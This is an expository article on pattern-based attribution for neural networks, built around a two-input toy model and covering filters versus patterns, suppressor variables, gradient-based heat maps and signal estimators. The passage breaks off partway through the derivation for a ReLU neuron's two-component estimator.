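# Pattern-based attribution for deep networks: from filters and patterns to PatternNet, PatternAttribution and concept directions

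## Filters, patterns, signals and distractors in a linear model

Pattern-based attribution is a family of methods that explain the output of a trained machine-learning model, most often a deep neural network that classifies images. An attribution divides the model's output among its inputs, which for an image are the pixels, and researchers usually display it as a heat map. Most attribution methods use only the model, but pattern-based methods also use the statistics of the data, because a model's weights depend on the noise in the data as well as on what the model detects.

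The idea comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a linear classifier can put large weights on sensors that do not pick up the brain process under study. They also derived a formula that converts these weights into a map of where the process appears. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, extended the formula to deep networks with two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. A linear model with two inputs is enough to show both the problem and the formula.

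### A model with two inputs

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With inputs x = (x₁, x₂) and weights w = (w₁, w₂), its output is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Kindermans and colleagues build their example from two numbers: y, which lies between −1 and 1 and which the model should extract, and e, a random number independent of y. The model has access to neither of them directly. Its input is

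x = y(1, 0) + e(1, 1),

so that x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e. The weights w = (1, −1) recover y exactly, since w·x = (y + e) − e = y. If y is 0.5 and e is 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2 and the output is 0.5. If e drops to −7, the inputs become −6.5 and −7, and the output is still 0.5.

The second input, x₂, contains no information about y, so a model with only x₂ could do no better than guess. If y and e have the same variance, a model with only x₁ would account for half of the variance of y. With both inputs, the model accounts for all of it. x₂ is useful because it contains e, which lets the model remove e from x₁, and its weight is as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁.

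The weight vector w = (1, −1) is the *filter*, which specifies how to extract the output from the data. The *pattern* is the direction in which the input varies, on average, as the output varies. Here it is (1, 0), because a change in y changes x₁ by the same amount and does not change x₂. The *signal* is the part of the input that varies with y, which is y(1, 0) = (y, 0). The remainder, e(1, 1) = (e, e), is the *distractor*, which carries no information about y and which a good filter cancels. The filter therefore gives w·a = 1 for the pattern a = (1, 0) and w·d = 0 for the distractor's direction d = (1, 1). The input x₂ is a *suppressor variable*, meaning that it has no statistical association with y but helps prediction because the model can use it to cancel noise in x₁. A suppressor is one of the inputs, whereas the distractor is a component of the data, present here in both inputs.

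Suppression is an old topic in regression analysis. The classical definition, which *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* restates for medical researchers, covers any variable that has zero correlation with the outcome and still improves the fit when the analyst adds it to the regression. The standardized weight on such a variable follows from the textbook formula for two inputs,

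β₂ = (r_y2 − r₁₂ r_y1) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r_y1 and r_y2 are the correlations of the inputs with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Setting r_y2 to zero leaves −r₁₂ r_y1 / (1 − r₁₂²), which is nonzero as soon as x₁ correlates both with the outcome and with x₂. The weight on a suppressor is therefore no symptom of a badly fitted model.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure shifts with age. A good model will then use age to correct the blood-pressure reading, which makes age a suppressor. They suggest that lighting or weather could play the same role in photographs.

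A suppressor can even receive the largest weight in the model. In another example from the neuroimaging paper, two classes differ in their mean on the first channel only, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the channel without class information gets twice the weight of the other. The classifier's output correlates with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the general case for two classes with Gaussian noise in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in the two inputs and correlation c between them, the optimal weights have the ratio w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂. This ratio depends only on the noise and can be arbitrarily large.

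### Forward and backward models

Haufe and colleagues motivate the distinction with two uses of brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where in the brain a function originates. A brain-computer interface for a paralyzed patient only has to read the patient's mental state accurately, regardless of which electrodes contribute or why. Researchers often fit a classifier, which suits the interface, but then treat its weights as a map of the brain. A surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

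The two purposes call for models that run in opposite directions. A *forward model* expresses the data in terms of hidden sources:

x = As + ε.

Here s is the list of sources, ε is noise, and each column of the matrix A is the pattern of one source. A *backward model* estimates the sources from the data:

ŝ = Wᵀx,

where each column of W is the filter for one source. Machine-learning researchers usually call the forward model generative and the backward model discriminative. In the toy example the forward model is x = (1, 0)y + ε, with the distractor e(1, 1) as its noise, and the backward model is ŷ = x₁ − x₂.

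Each entry of a pattern gives the strength and sign with which a source appears in a channel. The entries of a filter cannot be read this way, because a filter has to amplify the source while suppressing everything else. If it only had to amplify the source, the best filter would be the pattern itself. Suppression moves the filter away from the pattern and toward a direction perpendicular to the strongest noise. Each weight combines both effects, so even its sign may differ from the sign with which the source appears in that channel.

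### From filter to pattern

A backward model can nevertheless supply a forward model, provided that one also has the covariance of the data. Haufe and colleagues proved that for any set of filters W that extract linearly independent sources there is exactly one forward model whose noise is uncorrelated with those sources, and that its patterns are

A = cov[x] W cov[ŝ]⁻¹.

The matrix cov[x] holds the variances of the inputs on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere, and cov[ŝ] holds the same quantities for the extracted sources. For a model with one output, ŷ = w·x, the derivation takes a few lines. Write the data as x = aŷ + ε, with ε uncorrelated with ŷ. Take the covariance of both sides with ŷ. The noise term drops out, which leaves cov[x, ŷ] = a var[ŷ]. Since ŷ = w·x, the left side equals cov[x]w, and var[ŷ] equals w·cov[x]w. Hence

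a = cov[x, ŷ] / var[ŷ] = cov[x]w / (w·cov[x]w).

Each entry of a is the slope from regressing one input on the output, or the average change in that input when the output rises by one. The filter came from regressing the output on the inputs.

For the toy data, write V for the variance of y and E for the variance of e. The variance of x₁ is V + E, the variance of x₂ is E, and the covariance between them is also E, because e is all that they share. With w = (1, −1), the calculation runs as follows:

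- cov[x]w = ((V + E) − E, E − E) = (V, 0)
- w·cov[x]w = 1·V + (−1)·0 = V
- a = (V, 0)/V = (1, 0)

The distractor's variance cancels, so the pattern doesn't depend on how strong the distractor is. Multiplying the pattern by the output gives the signal, a(w·x) = (y, 0), and subtracting the signal from x leaves the distractor, (e, e). The classifier with weights (1, 2) also has a pattern proportional to (1, 0). Wilming and colleagues find that the suppressor's pattern entry is exactly zero at every value of the noise correlation.

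Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated recordings from 64 channels. Each of the 100 simulations mixed a class-dependent source, random noise, and a much stronger distractor that overlapped with the source in one corner of the sensor grid. Patterns computed from logistic-regression classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The filters correlated with it at only 0.44 without regularization, and at 0.65 and 0.76 under two common penalties on the size of the weights. All the filters had large weights in a corner of the grid where the source was absent.

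They also analyzed a recording of electrical brain activity from a resting volunteer. Nobody knows the true pattern for this recording, but a partial check is possible because a small source inside the head produces a characteristic map on the scalp. For five components of the recording, the map of the best-fitting single source correlated with the pattern at 0.96 to 0.98 and with the filter at only 0.27 to 0.56.

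Filters still need to be converted into patterns when most of their weights are forced to zero, a common way to make a model easier to interpret. A sparse filter may extract a source that appears in many channels, and a filter with many nonzero weights may extract a source that appears in only one.

A pattern computed with this formula is only as good as its filter. If the filter's output still contains noise, the channels that pick up this noise will have nonzero entries in the pattern. A brain process that merely tends to accompany the target will appear there too. For ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern hardly depends on the model. The least-squares filter is w = cov[x]⁻¹cov[x, y], so multiplying it by cov[x] gives back cov[x, y], the covariance of each input with the target. An analyst could compute that one input at a time without fitting a model. Haufe and colleagues accept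 that least-squares decoding improves the prediction of the target but that its pattern adds nothing to a channel-by-channel analysis. With regularization or another loss function, the equivalence is no longer exact.

### Why the weights alone cannot reveal the pattern

The weights can be read directly when the filter and pattern point the same way, which by the formula happens when cov[x]w is a multiple of w. The simplest case is uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. If the inputs are uncorrelated but differ in variance, each pattern entry is the weight times the variance of that input, up to a common factor, so the pattern has the same signs and zeros as the filter but different relative sizes. According to Haufe and colleagues, channels in neuroimaging data are hardly ever uncorrelated.

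In the setting of the toy example, the filter and pattern point in the same direction when the distractor is perpendicular to the signal, or when there is no structured distractor and the noise is equally strong in every direction. Kindermans and colleagues explain that no choice of weights can subtract such noise. The noise shrinks the weights instead, and the shortest w with w·a = 1 lies along a. In a trained model, unstructured noise pulls the filter toward the pattern while structured distractors turn it away.

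Small changes to the toy data show how loosely the two vectors hang together. In the table, y and e are again independent.

| Data | Filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = y + e, x₂ = e | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ = e, x₂ = e − y | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| x₁ and x₂ independent with equal variance, target x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | (½, −½) |
| x₁ = y + e, x₂ = −e | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ = y, x₂ = e | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

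The filter (1, −1) occurs with three different patterns. In the original data, x₂ is the suppressor. If x₁ = e and x₂ = e − y, the weights are the same but x₁ is the suppressor. When the inputs are independent, there is no suppressor, and both inputs contribute information about the target. Haufe and colleagues make the same point in their 2024 paper, noting that weights that cancel noise in one dataset would combine separate pieces of evidence on independent inputs. Conversely, the pattern (1, 0) occurs with three different filters, because the filter must change direction whenever the distractor does. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weight vector.

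*Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) states the two conditions on a filter for any number of inputs. The filter's product with the target's pattern must be 1, and its product with every distractor's pattern must be 0. Someone who knows only the filter w can check whether a proposed pattern a satisfies w·a = 1, but can't identify the target's pattern this way, because infinitely many vectors satisfy that equation. The covariance of the data provides the information needed to choose among them.

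### Neurons, layers and gradients

A deep network chains many linear models together with a simple nonlinear step between them. A *neuron* computes w·x, usually plus a constant. In the networks discussed here, it then applies a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A *layer* is a set of neurons that share the same inputs, and their outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Each neuron has its own filter, and therefore its own signal, distractor and pattern, all relative to the data it receives from the layer below.

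The *gradient* of the output with respect to the input lists, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. For a linear model, the gradient is w, whatever the input. For a network, the standard algorithm for computing it is *backpropagation*, which starts at the chosen output and works backward one layer at a time. It multiplies by each layer's weights and sets to zero whatever would pass through a ReLU that was inactive for this input. If a network has one layer of ReLU neurons, whose filters are the columns of W, and its output is the sum of their activations weighted by v, then the gradient is W(g ⊙ v), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and g contains a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. This gradient is a weighted sum of the active neurons' filters.

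A *saliency map* is a picture of the gradient of one class score for one image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed them for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). For a single ReLU neuron with the toy filter and a positive y, the saliency map is (1, −1). It is as strong at x₂, which is independent of y, as at x₁. Kindermans and colleagues argue that explanations of deep networks behave the same way, but other researchers dispute that crediting x₂ is a mistake, since the model needs it to compute y.

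## What gradient-based explanations show

Heat maps built from gradients look alike but can display different things. Kindermans and colleagues distinguish three: the *function*, which is the set of operations the network uses to extract its output from the input; the *signal* in a particular input; and the *attribution* of the output to the parts of that input.

For the toy model with y = 0.5 and e = 2, the function is the filter (1, −1) and the signal is (0.5, 0). Kindermans and colleagues define the ideal attribution for a linear model as the elementwise product of the filter and the signal, which here is (1 × 0.5, −1 × 0) = (0.5, 0). The attribution equals the signal only because the first weight is 1. The attribution is in the units of the output, and the signal is in the units of the inputs. If someone recorded x₁ in units a thousand times smaller, the filter would become (0.001, −1)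 and the signal (500, 0), but the attribution would still be (0.5, 0).

### How the methods work

The saliency map describes the function the network computes. Such maps often look speckled, so *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. The paper leaves open whether the speckle reflects how networks classify or has a more superficial cause.

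DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation are meant to display the signal. Both use backpropagation but treat the ReLUs differently. DeConvNet sets negative scores to zero during the backward pass, instead of the scores at inactive neurons. Guided Backpropagation sets both to zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces an attribution by passing the value of the chosen output back through the network, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs. Under its basic rule, the *z-rule*, a neuron with score r passes r wᵢxᵢ / (w·x) to input i, so the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

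The Deep Taylor Decomposition generalizes this rule. It uses a reference input x₀, called the root point, with w·x₀ = 0, and replaces xᵢ in the numerator with xᵢ − x₀ᵢ. Setting x₀ to zero recovers the z-rule. Kindermans and colleagues point out that choosing a root point amounts to guessing the distractor, because x₀ contributes nothing to the neuron's output and the remainder, x − x₀, is taken to be the signal.

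Integrated Gradients is also an attribution method. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, derived it from a list of properties that they think any attribution should have. It compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

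*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). If the output for the baseline x′ is near zero, the scores therefore add up to roughly the whole output f(x).

All of these rules simplify for a linear model. It has no ReLUs, so DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation return the gradient unchanged. In the z-rule, the starting score r = w·x cancels the denominator. For Integrated Gradients, the gradient is w at every point on the line, so the integral is wᵢ.

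| Method | Intended to show | Result for a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency map) | Function | w |
| DeConvNet | Signal | w |
| Guided Backpropagation | Signal | w |
| LRP, z-rule | Attribution | w ⊙ x |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition | Attribution | w ⊙ (x − x₀) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Attribution | w ⊙ x |

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved that the z-rule equals the gradient multiplied by the input in any deep network built from ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several activations), provided that constant terms count as inputs. The proof repeats the cancellation from the linear case. The output's score equals its activation, which cancels the denominator and gives each activation in the layer below a score equal to that activation times its gradient. Those activations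 are the denominators one layer further down, so they cancel in turn. Integrated Gradients does not simplify this way in a deep network, because the gradient changes along the line.

### Three ways to divide the same output

For the same toy input, x = (2.5, 2), the output is 0.5. Each attribution rule multiplies the filter by an estimate of the signal.

| Rule | Supposed signal | Attribution | Sum |
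|---|---|---|---|
| Input times weight (z-rule) | x = (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) | 0.5 |
| Filter-based | (w·x) w/(w·w) = (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| Pattern-based | (w·x) a = (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

The z-rule treats the entire input as signal. Its two scores are several times larger than the output because they contain the distractor, once with each sign. At e = −7 the scores become −6.5 and 7, although the output is the same. The distractor cancels when the forward pass adds the two products, but an attribution keeps them separate. Kindermans and colleagues blame these distractor terms for the noisy look of z-rule heat maps.

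The filter-based rule, called the w²-rule in the deep Taylor framework, places the signal along the weight vector. Its scores do not depend on e, but it gives equal credit to an input that contains y and one that does not. Only the pattern-based rule recovers the signal (0.5, 0).

All three attributions add up to the output, so the sum cannot show which one is right. Any vector u with w·u ≠ 0 yields a supposed signal, (w·x)u/(w·u), whose attribution also sums to the output. For example, u = (0, 1) gives the attribution (0, 0.5), which assigns all the credit to the suppressor.

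In their 2016 paper, Kindermans and colleagues identified the assumptions about the data behind each rule. The z-rule is appropriate when there is no noise or distractor, and the w²-rule when the signal varies along the gradient. They compared several rules on MNIST images of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons and adding increasing amounts of noise. The z-rule's heat maps were crisp on clean images, partly because multiplying by the input blanks out every black pixel, but got worse as the noise increased. The heat maps from a pattern-based rule changed much less and concentrated on the center of the image, where the digits differ. However, they often marked the black area beside a digit as more important than the digit itself. Kindermans and colleagues judged the heat maps by eye and called the evaluation preliminary.

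### The argument from linear models

Kindermans and colleagues use the linear case to criticize explanations of deep networks. Their argument has four premises:

- A method for explaining neural networks should work on linear models, which are the simplest neural networks.
- The right explanation of a linear model is the signal, or the attribution computed from it.
- DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation and LRP do not give this explanation.
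- Deep networks also have to cancel structured distractors, so the failure carries over to them.

The toy data confirm that the existing methods do not recover the signal. The plain gradient still describes the function accurately, since it returns the filter exactly. Whether an explanation should report the signal is disputed. The other two premises concern how far a linear model can stand in for a deep one.

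It is reasonable to require explanation methods to work on linear models, partly because a ReLU network is linear in a small region around almost any input. As long as the same neurons stay active, its output is the gradient times the input plus a constant. Reading a deep network's gradient as a map of the signal therefore relies on the same inference that fails for the toy model.

But the linear case can be a poor guide to what a method does in a deep network. Guided Backpropagation reduces to w for a linear model, yet in deep networks it produces crisp pictures that look like the input. A network with one hidden layer and no constant terms shows why. Its gradient is the sum of the active neurons' filters, each multiplied by its neuron's output weight. Each of these filters has a positive product with the input, because a neuron is active only when that product is positive. Terms with negative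 output weights therefore lower the gradient's product with the input, and Guided Backpropagation deletes exactly those terms.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proves results of this kind for a backward rule that keeps only the terms on the same side as the input. If there are enough filters and they point evenly in all directions, the rule returns approximately the input. The input contains the distractor as well as the signal, so the objection to Guided Backpropagation still holds, but for a different reason than in the linear model.

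Gradients of deep networks can also mislead in a way that the toy model does not capture. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images by stacking two blocks in random order. One block contained a digit that determined the class, and the other a fixed square with two diagonals. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues attribute this to *feature leakage*, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the task. Replacing a filter with a single pattern for the whole dataset would not solve this, because the digit can appear in either position.

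They also tested gradients on four standard image collections. For each trained network, they ranked the pixels of every image by gradient size, then trained new networks on two datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked pixels. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the first dataset should give higher accuracy. It did for simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers, but some other ordinary networks failed the test badly. Working on linear models is a sensible minimum requirement, but a method that meets it can therefore still go wrong on a deep network.

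### Structured distractors and unstructured noise

To see how strongly unstructured noise pulls the filter toward the pattern, add independent noise of variance t to each input of the toy model and let the distractor e have variance 1. If V is the variance of y, the inputs have variances V + 1 + t and 1 + t, their covariance is 1, and their covariances with y are (V, 0). The least-squares filter cov[x]⁻¹cov[x, y] is then proportional to

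(1 + t, −1).

Without noise, this is the original filter. As t grows, the filter turns toward the pattern, whose direction stays at (1, 0). Signal strength affects the filter's length but not its direction.

| Noise variance t | Filter direction | Angle to the pattern | Variance of y captured on noise-free data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 45° | 100% |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 27° | 80% |
| 3 | (4, −1) | 14° | 64% |
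| 9 | (10, −1) | 6° | 55% |

The last column gives the squared correlation between y and the output when the noise is absent, assuming that y also has variance 1. Its lower limit is 50%, the value for x₁ alone. A weight penalty of t(w₁² + w₂²) produces the same filters as the noise. Developers of deep networks routinely use such a penalty, known as weight decay, so training pushes networks somewhat toward filters like these.

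How far a real network's filters lie from its patterns therefore depends on the balance between structured distractors and unstructured noise, which theory cannot determine. Kindermans and colleagues rely mainly on measurements from the image classifier VGG-16, in which directions learned from data captured more of the signal than the weights did. They also argue that each layer makes a network insensitive to more kinds of change in the input, and that it can do this by canceling distractors. This argument is only suggestive, because max-pooling also makes a network insensitive to small shifts without canceling anything.

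Brain recordings provide some evidence that the problem is not always severe. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) took five minutes of resting activity from electrodes implanted in a patient with epilepsy and split it into trials of two made-up conditions. They added an artificial signal to one condition, so the noise was real but the signal's location was known. The signal covered from 2 to all 38 of the usable channels, at 1 to 8 times the noise level. They trained two linear classifiers: a support vector machine, which places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, and a variant that favors using few channels.

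Both classifiers ranked some channels without signal too high, but only when the signal was weak, and these channels seldom reached the top ten. Averaged over all conditions, the cosine between the support vector machine's channel weights and the true signal was 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement. Channel-by-channel statistical tests also produced false positives when the signal was strong.

These results limit the neuroimaging critique without refuting it. In the least-squares calculation above, a stronger signal does not change the filter's direction at all. The support vector machine probably behaves differently because it gains little from canceling noise when the classes are widely separated, so its boundary follows the difference between them. The experiment also did not vary the correlations in the noise, which determine how much weight a suppressor receives. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda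 acknowledge this, and also that an analyst with real data cannot easily tell which of the simulated situations applies.

### Gradients and the data manifold

Other research compares gradients with the directions in which natural images vary. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural images are thought to occupy a thin, curved surface, the *data manifold*, within the space of all possible images. The *tangent space* at each image contains the small changes that keep the image on this surface. A gradient with a large component outside the tangent space points toward changes that don't occur in natural images.

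Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the fraction of the gradient's length that remains after projection onto the tangent space. The tangent space of real photographs is unknown, so in one experiment they used a generative model to produce 1,024-pixel images of digits from 10 adjustable numbers. The tangent space then has exactly 10 dimensions, and the fraction for a random vector would be about √(10/1024) ≈ 0.1. The gradients of an ordinary classifier averaged 0.31, and multiplying the gradient by the input raised this to 0.40.

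During training, the fraction of the gradient that lies in the tangent space started at the random level, rose quickly, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. High accuracy does not guarantee that the gradient lies in this space. Bordt and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which a network makes no errors, but its gradient lies in the tangent space for only about half of the inputs and is perpendicular to it for the rest.

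More recent measurements on face images are even less favorable. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that reconstruct a classifier's private training images. They took images from a generator and computed the gradient of the classifier's loss at each one. This gradient is a combination of the gradients of the class scores. In classifiers with ordinary training, it aligned with the generator's tangent space only slightly better than random vectors did.

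However, poor alignment is not evidence of structured distractors. If the toy data had a third input that was always zero, any weight on it would leave the output unchanged. The filter could then be (1, −1, 5), with most of its length outside the plane that contains the data. The pattern would still be (1, 0, 0), because multiplying by the covariance removes any component along which the data do not vary. By contrast, the original toy data fill the whole plane, so the filter (1, −1) lies entirely within the tangent space but still differs from the pattern. A speckled gradient may contain weights that cancel distractors, weights on directions in which the data do not vary, or both.

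### How robust training changes the gradient

Adversarial training adds inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes to the training data so that the network learns to resist such changes. It also makes gradients look much more like recognizable objects. In the digit experiment by Bordt and colleagues, it raised the average fraction in the tangent space from 0.31 to 0.68, and alignment improved on the other datasets they tested. On the two-block images of Shah and colleagues, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the uninformative block. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses this property by measuring distances between images inside adversarially trained networks, so that the changes it proposes to an image tend to look natural.

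Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the effect by comparing sensitivity to changes on and off the manifold. For a very small random change u, the output changes by approximately the dot product of the gradient and u. The gradient therefore lies in the tangent space exactly when the output does not respond to small changes perpendicular to that space. Robust training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, but a network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to classify, so training reduces off-manifold sensitivity first.

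Their experiments on small photographs fit this account. As the robustness term grew stronger, sensitivity off the manifold fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. At still higher strengths, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients most resembled those of a generative image model when the robustness term was of intermediate strength.

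Srinivas and colleagues go further and claim that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies on the *signal manifold*, with zeros at all pixels that are independent of the class. Suppressors, such as the one in the two-class problem of Wilming and colleagues, are counterexamples. Srinivas and colleagues support their claim by arguing that a linear model minimizes its squared error by giving zero weight to any input uncorrelated with the target, but x₂ in the toy model is such an input and has the weight −1. The claim holds only if the uninformative pixels do not help to cancel noise in the informative ones. Srinivas and colleagues tested it on digits with a fixed letter "A" placed above or below, which met this condition too closely to reveal the problem.

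Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* why the gradients of robust networks are close to zero at most pixels. They study networks with one hidden layer and attacks that may change every pixel by a small amount. As the data and the network grow and the permitted change shrinks at a suitable rate, an idealized form of adversarial training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one with a small combination of the average sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries and a measure of the network's complexity. For a linear model with weights w, this combination is |w₁| + |w₂| + … plus a multiple of the length of w. Penalizing absolute values is a standard way to force weights to zero.

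In the limit that Lunk and colleagues analyze, the suppressor in the toy model would keep its weight, because (1, −1) is the only linear filter that recovers y exactly. A penalty of fixed size, however, changes the filter. If y and e have variance 1, minimizing the squared error plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂|) gives (1 − λ, −1 + 1.5λ) until λ reaches ⅔, where the filter becomes (⅓, 0). The gradient then points along the pattern, but the model no longer uses x₂ and captures only half of the variance of y. Robust training can thus bring the gradient closer to the signal by producing a different, less accurate model, whereas the pattern formula does not change the model.

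## Estimating the signal of a single neuron

In the toy model, we can compare an estimated signal with the true one, but in a trained network we don't know which part of a neuron's input is signal. Kindermans and colleagues therefore needed a *signal estimator*, which is a rule S(x) that estimates the signal in the input x, and a way to score the estimate without knowing the true signal. In this section, y is the neuron's output w·x before any ReLU, and the *residual* x − S(x) estimates the distractor.

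### Why the definitions do not determine the signal

The signal s must account for the whole output and the distractor d for none of it, so w·s = y and w·d = 0. For the toy input x = (2.5, 2) and the filter w = (1, −1), every split of the form

s = (0.5 + c, c), d = (2 − c, 2 − c)

meets both conditions. The true signal has c = 0, the z-rule's has c = 2, and the filter-based one has c = −0.25. In general, one can add any vector perpendicular to w to the signal and subtract it from the distractor. With n inputs, this leaves n − 1 numbers undetermined, and they can differ from one input to the next. A neuron in one of the later convolutional layers of VGG-16 has 4,608 inputs, so 4,607 numbers remain open.

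Requiring the signal to lie along one fixed direction still does not determine it uniquely, because any direction not perpendicular to w works.

### Scoring an estimator by its residual

Kindermans and colleagues add a third requirement, which concerns the whole dataset. If S(x) contains everything that varies with y, it should be impossible to predict y from the residual. Their quality measure is

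ρ(S) = 1 − max_v corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x))).

The vector v assigns a weight to each entry of the residual, and the maximum is over all such vectors. ρ is 1 if no weighted sum of the residual's entries correlates with y, and 0 if some weighted sum reproduces y exactly.

Rescaling v does not change the correlation, so for a given estimator, a least-squares regression of y on the residual gives the best v. If this regression explains a fraction R² of the variance of y, then ρ = 1 − √R². When w·S(x) = y for every input, the residual is always perpendicular to w, so the residual's covariance matrix has no inverse. The regression then needs a pseudo-inverse or an iterative minimization of the squared error.

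In the toy model x = y(1, 0) + e(1, 1), every direction with w·u = 1 has the form u = (1 + k, k). The residual is then

x − yu = (e − ky)(1, 1).

All weighted sums of the residual's entries are multiples of e − ky. If y and e have variances V and E, the highest correlation of such a sum with y is |k|√V / √(k²V + E), which is zero only for k = 0. Among estimators that use a single direction, ρ is therefore highest for the pattern (1, 0). The filter's direction corresponds to k = −½, which gives a correlation of 0.45 and a ρ of 0.55 if both variances are 1.

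However, ρ does not measure how far an estimate is from the true signal. If the variance of e rises from 1 to 25, the error of the filter-based estimate stays the same, but ρ rises to 0.90 because the stronger distractor makes the leftover y harder to recover from the residual.

The score can also drop to 0 for a trivial reason. Suppose the toy data again include a third input that is always zero, and the filter is (1, −1, 0.01). The filter-based estimator then assigns the third input a signal of about 0.005y, so the residual there is about −0.005y. Multiplying this by about −200 recovers y exactly, so ρ falls from 0.55 to 0. A direction in which the data hardly vary can therefore determine the score even when its weight is tiny.

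### Two estimators that need no data

The *identity estimator*, S(x) = x, is the assumption behind the z-rule. Its residual is zero for every input, so the correlation in ρ is undefined (0/0). Setting this correlation to zero would give the estimator a perfect score, even though its estimated signal still contains the whole distractor.

*Learning Explanations from Language Data* (2018) shows that the problem is more general. It considers an artificial estimator that returns s + md, the true signal plus m times the distractor. The residual, (1 − m)d, is uncorrelated with y, so the estimator gets the top score however large m is. With m = 10 in the toy model, the estimated signal is (y + 10e, 10e), which is mostly distractor.

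The paper proposes a second criterion, ρ′, which is the difference between two terms. The first is meant to measure how much noise remains in the estimated signal, and the second how much signal remains in the residual. The first term could not detect leftover distractor if it were simply the best correlation that a weighted sum of S(x) can achieve with y, because w·(s + md) = y and the filter w therefore achieves a correlation of 1 for every m. It would have to measure how much of S(x) cannot be predicted from y. The paper leaves the evaluation of existing estimators to later research.

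The *filter-based estimator* avoids this fault, because its supposed signal is a fixed vector multiplied by y:

S(x) = w(w·x) / (w·w).

Kindermans and colleagues consider this the implicit assumption of DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation.

### The linear estimator

Kindermans and colleagues learn the direction from data by looking for an estimator with the best possible ρ. No weighted sum of the residual correlates with y if, and only if, each entry of the residual has zero covariance with y. Since covariances add, this condition becomes

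cov[x − S(x), y] = 0, or cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y].

The estimated signal must vary with the output exactly as the input does. The *linear estimator* assumes in addition that the signal is proportional to the output, S(x) = ay. Inserting this gives

cov[x, y] = cov[ay, y] = a var[y],

and therefore a = cov[x, y] / var[y]. This is the pattern from neuroimaging, reached here from a requirement on the residual and not from a forward model. A constant input, which stands in for the neuron's bias, does not vary with y and gets a pattern entry of zero.

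The covariance condition determines a only if we assume the form S(x) = ay. As Kindermans and colleagues note, covariance summarizes the data in a single statistic, so other estimators can satisfy the condition too. The artificial estimator s + md is one of them, but the linear form excludes it because ay has no distractor term. The linear form also excludes any signal whose direction depends on the size or sign of the output, and there is reason to expect such signals with a ReLU neuron.

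### Two patterns for a ReLU neuron

Because of the ReLU, it makes no difference to the rest of the network whether w·x is −1 or −100, so training has no reason to make the neuron cancel distractors accurately when it is inactive. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the inputs that activate a neuron may have a different signal and distractor from those that do not. Their *two-component estimator* uses a separate pattern for each group:

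S(x) = a₊(w·x) if w·x > 0, and a₋(w·x) otherwise.

The inactive group needs a pattern even though the ReLU discards its output. Without one, they argue, the residual would retain information about whether the neuron fired.

The derivation splits the covariance between the two groups. Let π₊ be the fraction of inputs with w·x > 0, E₊ and E₋ the averages within each group, and E the average over all inputs. Since cov[x, y] = E[xy] − E[x]E[y], the covariance is a weighted average of one term for each group:

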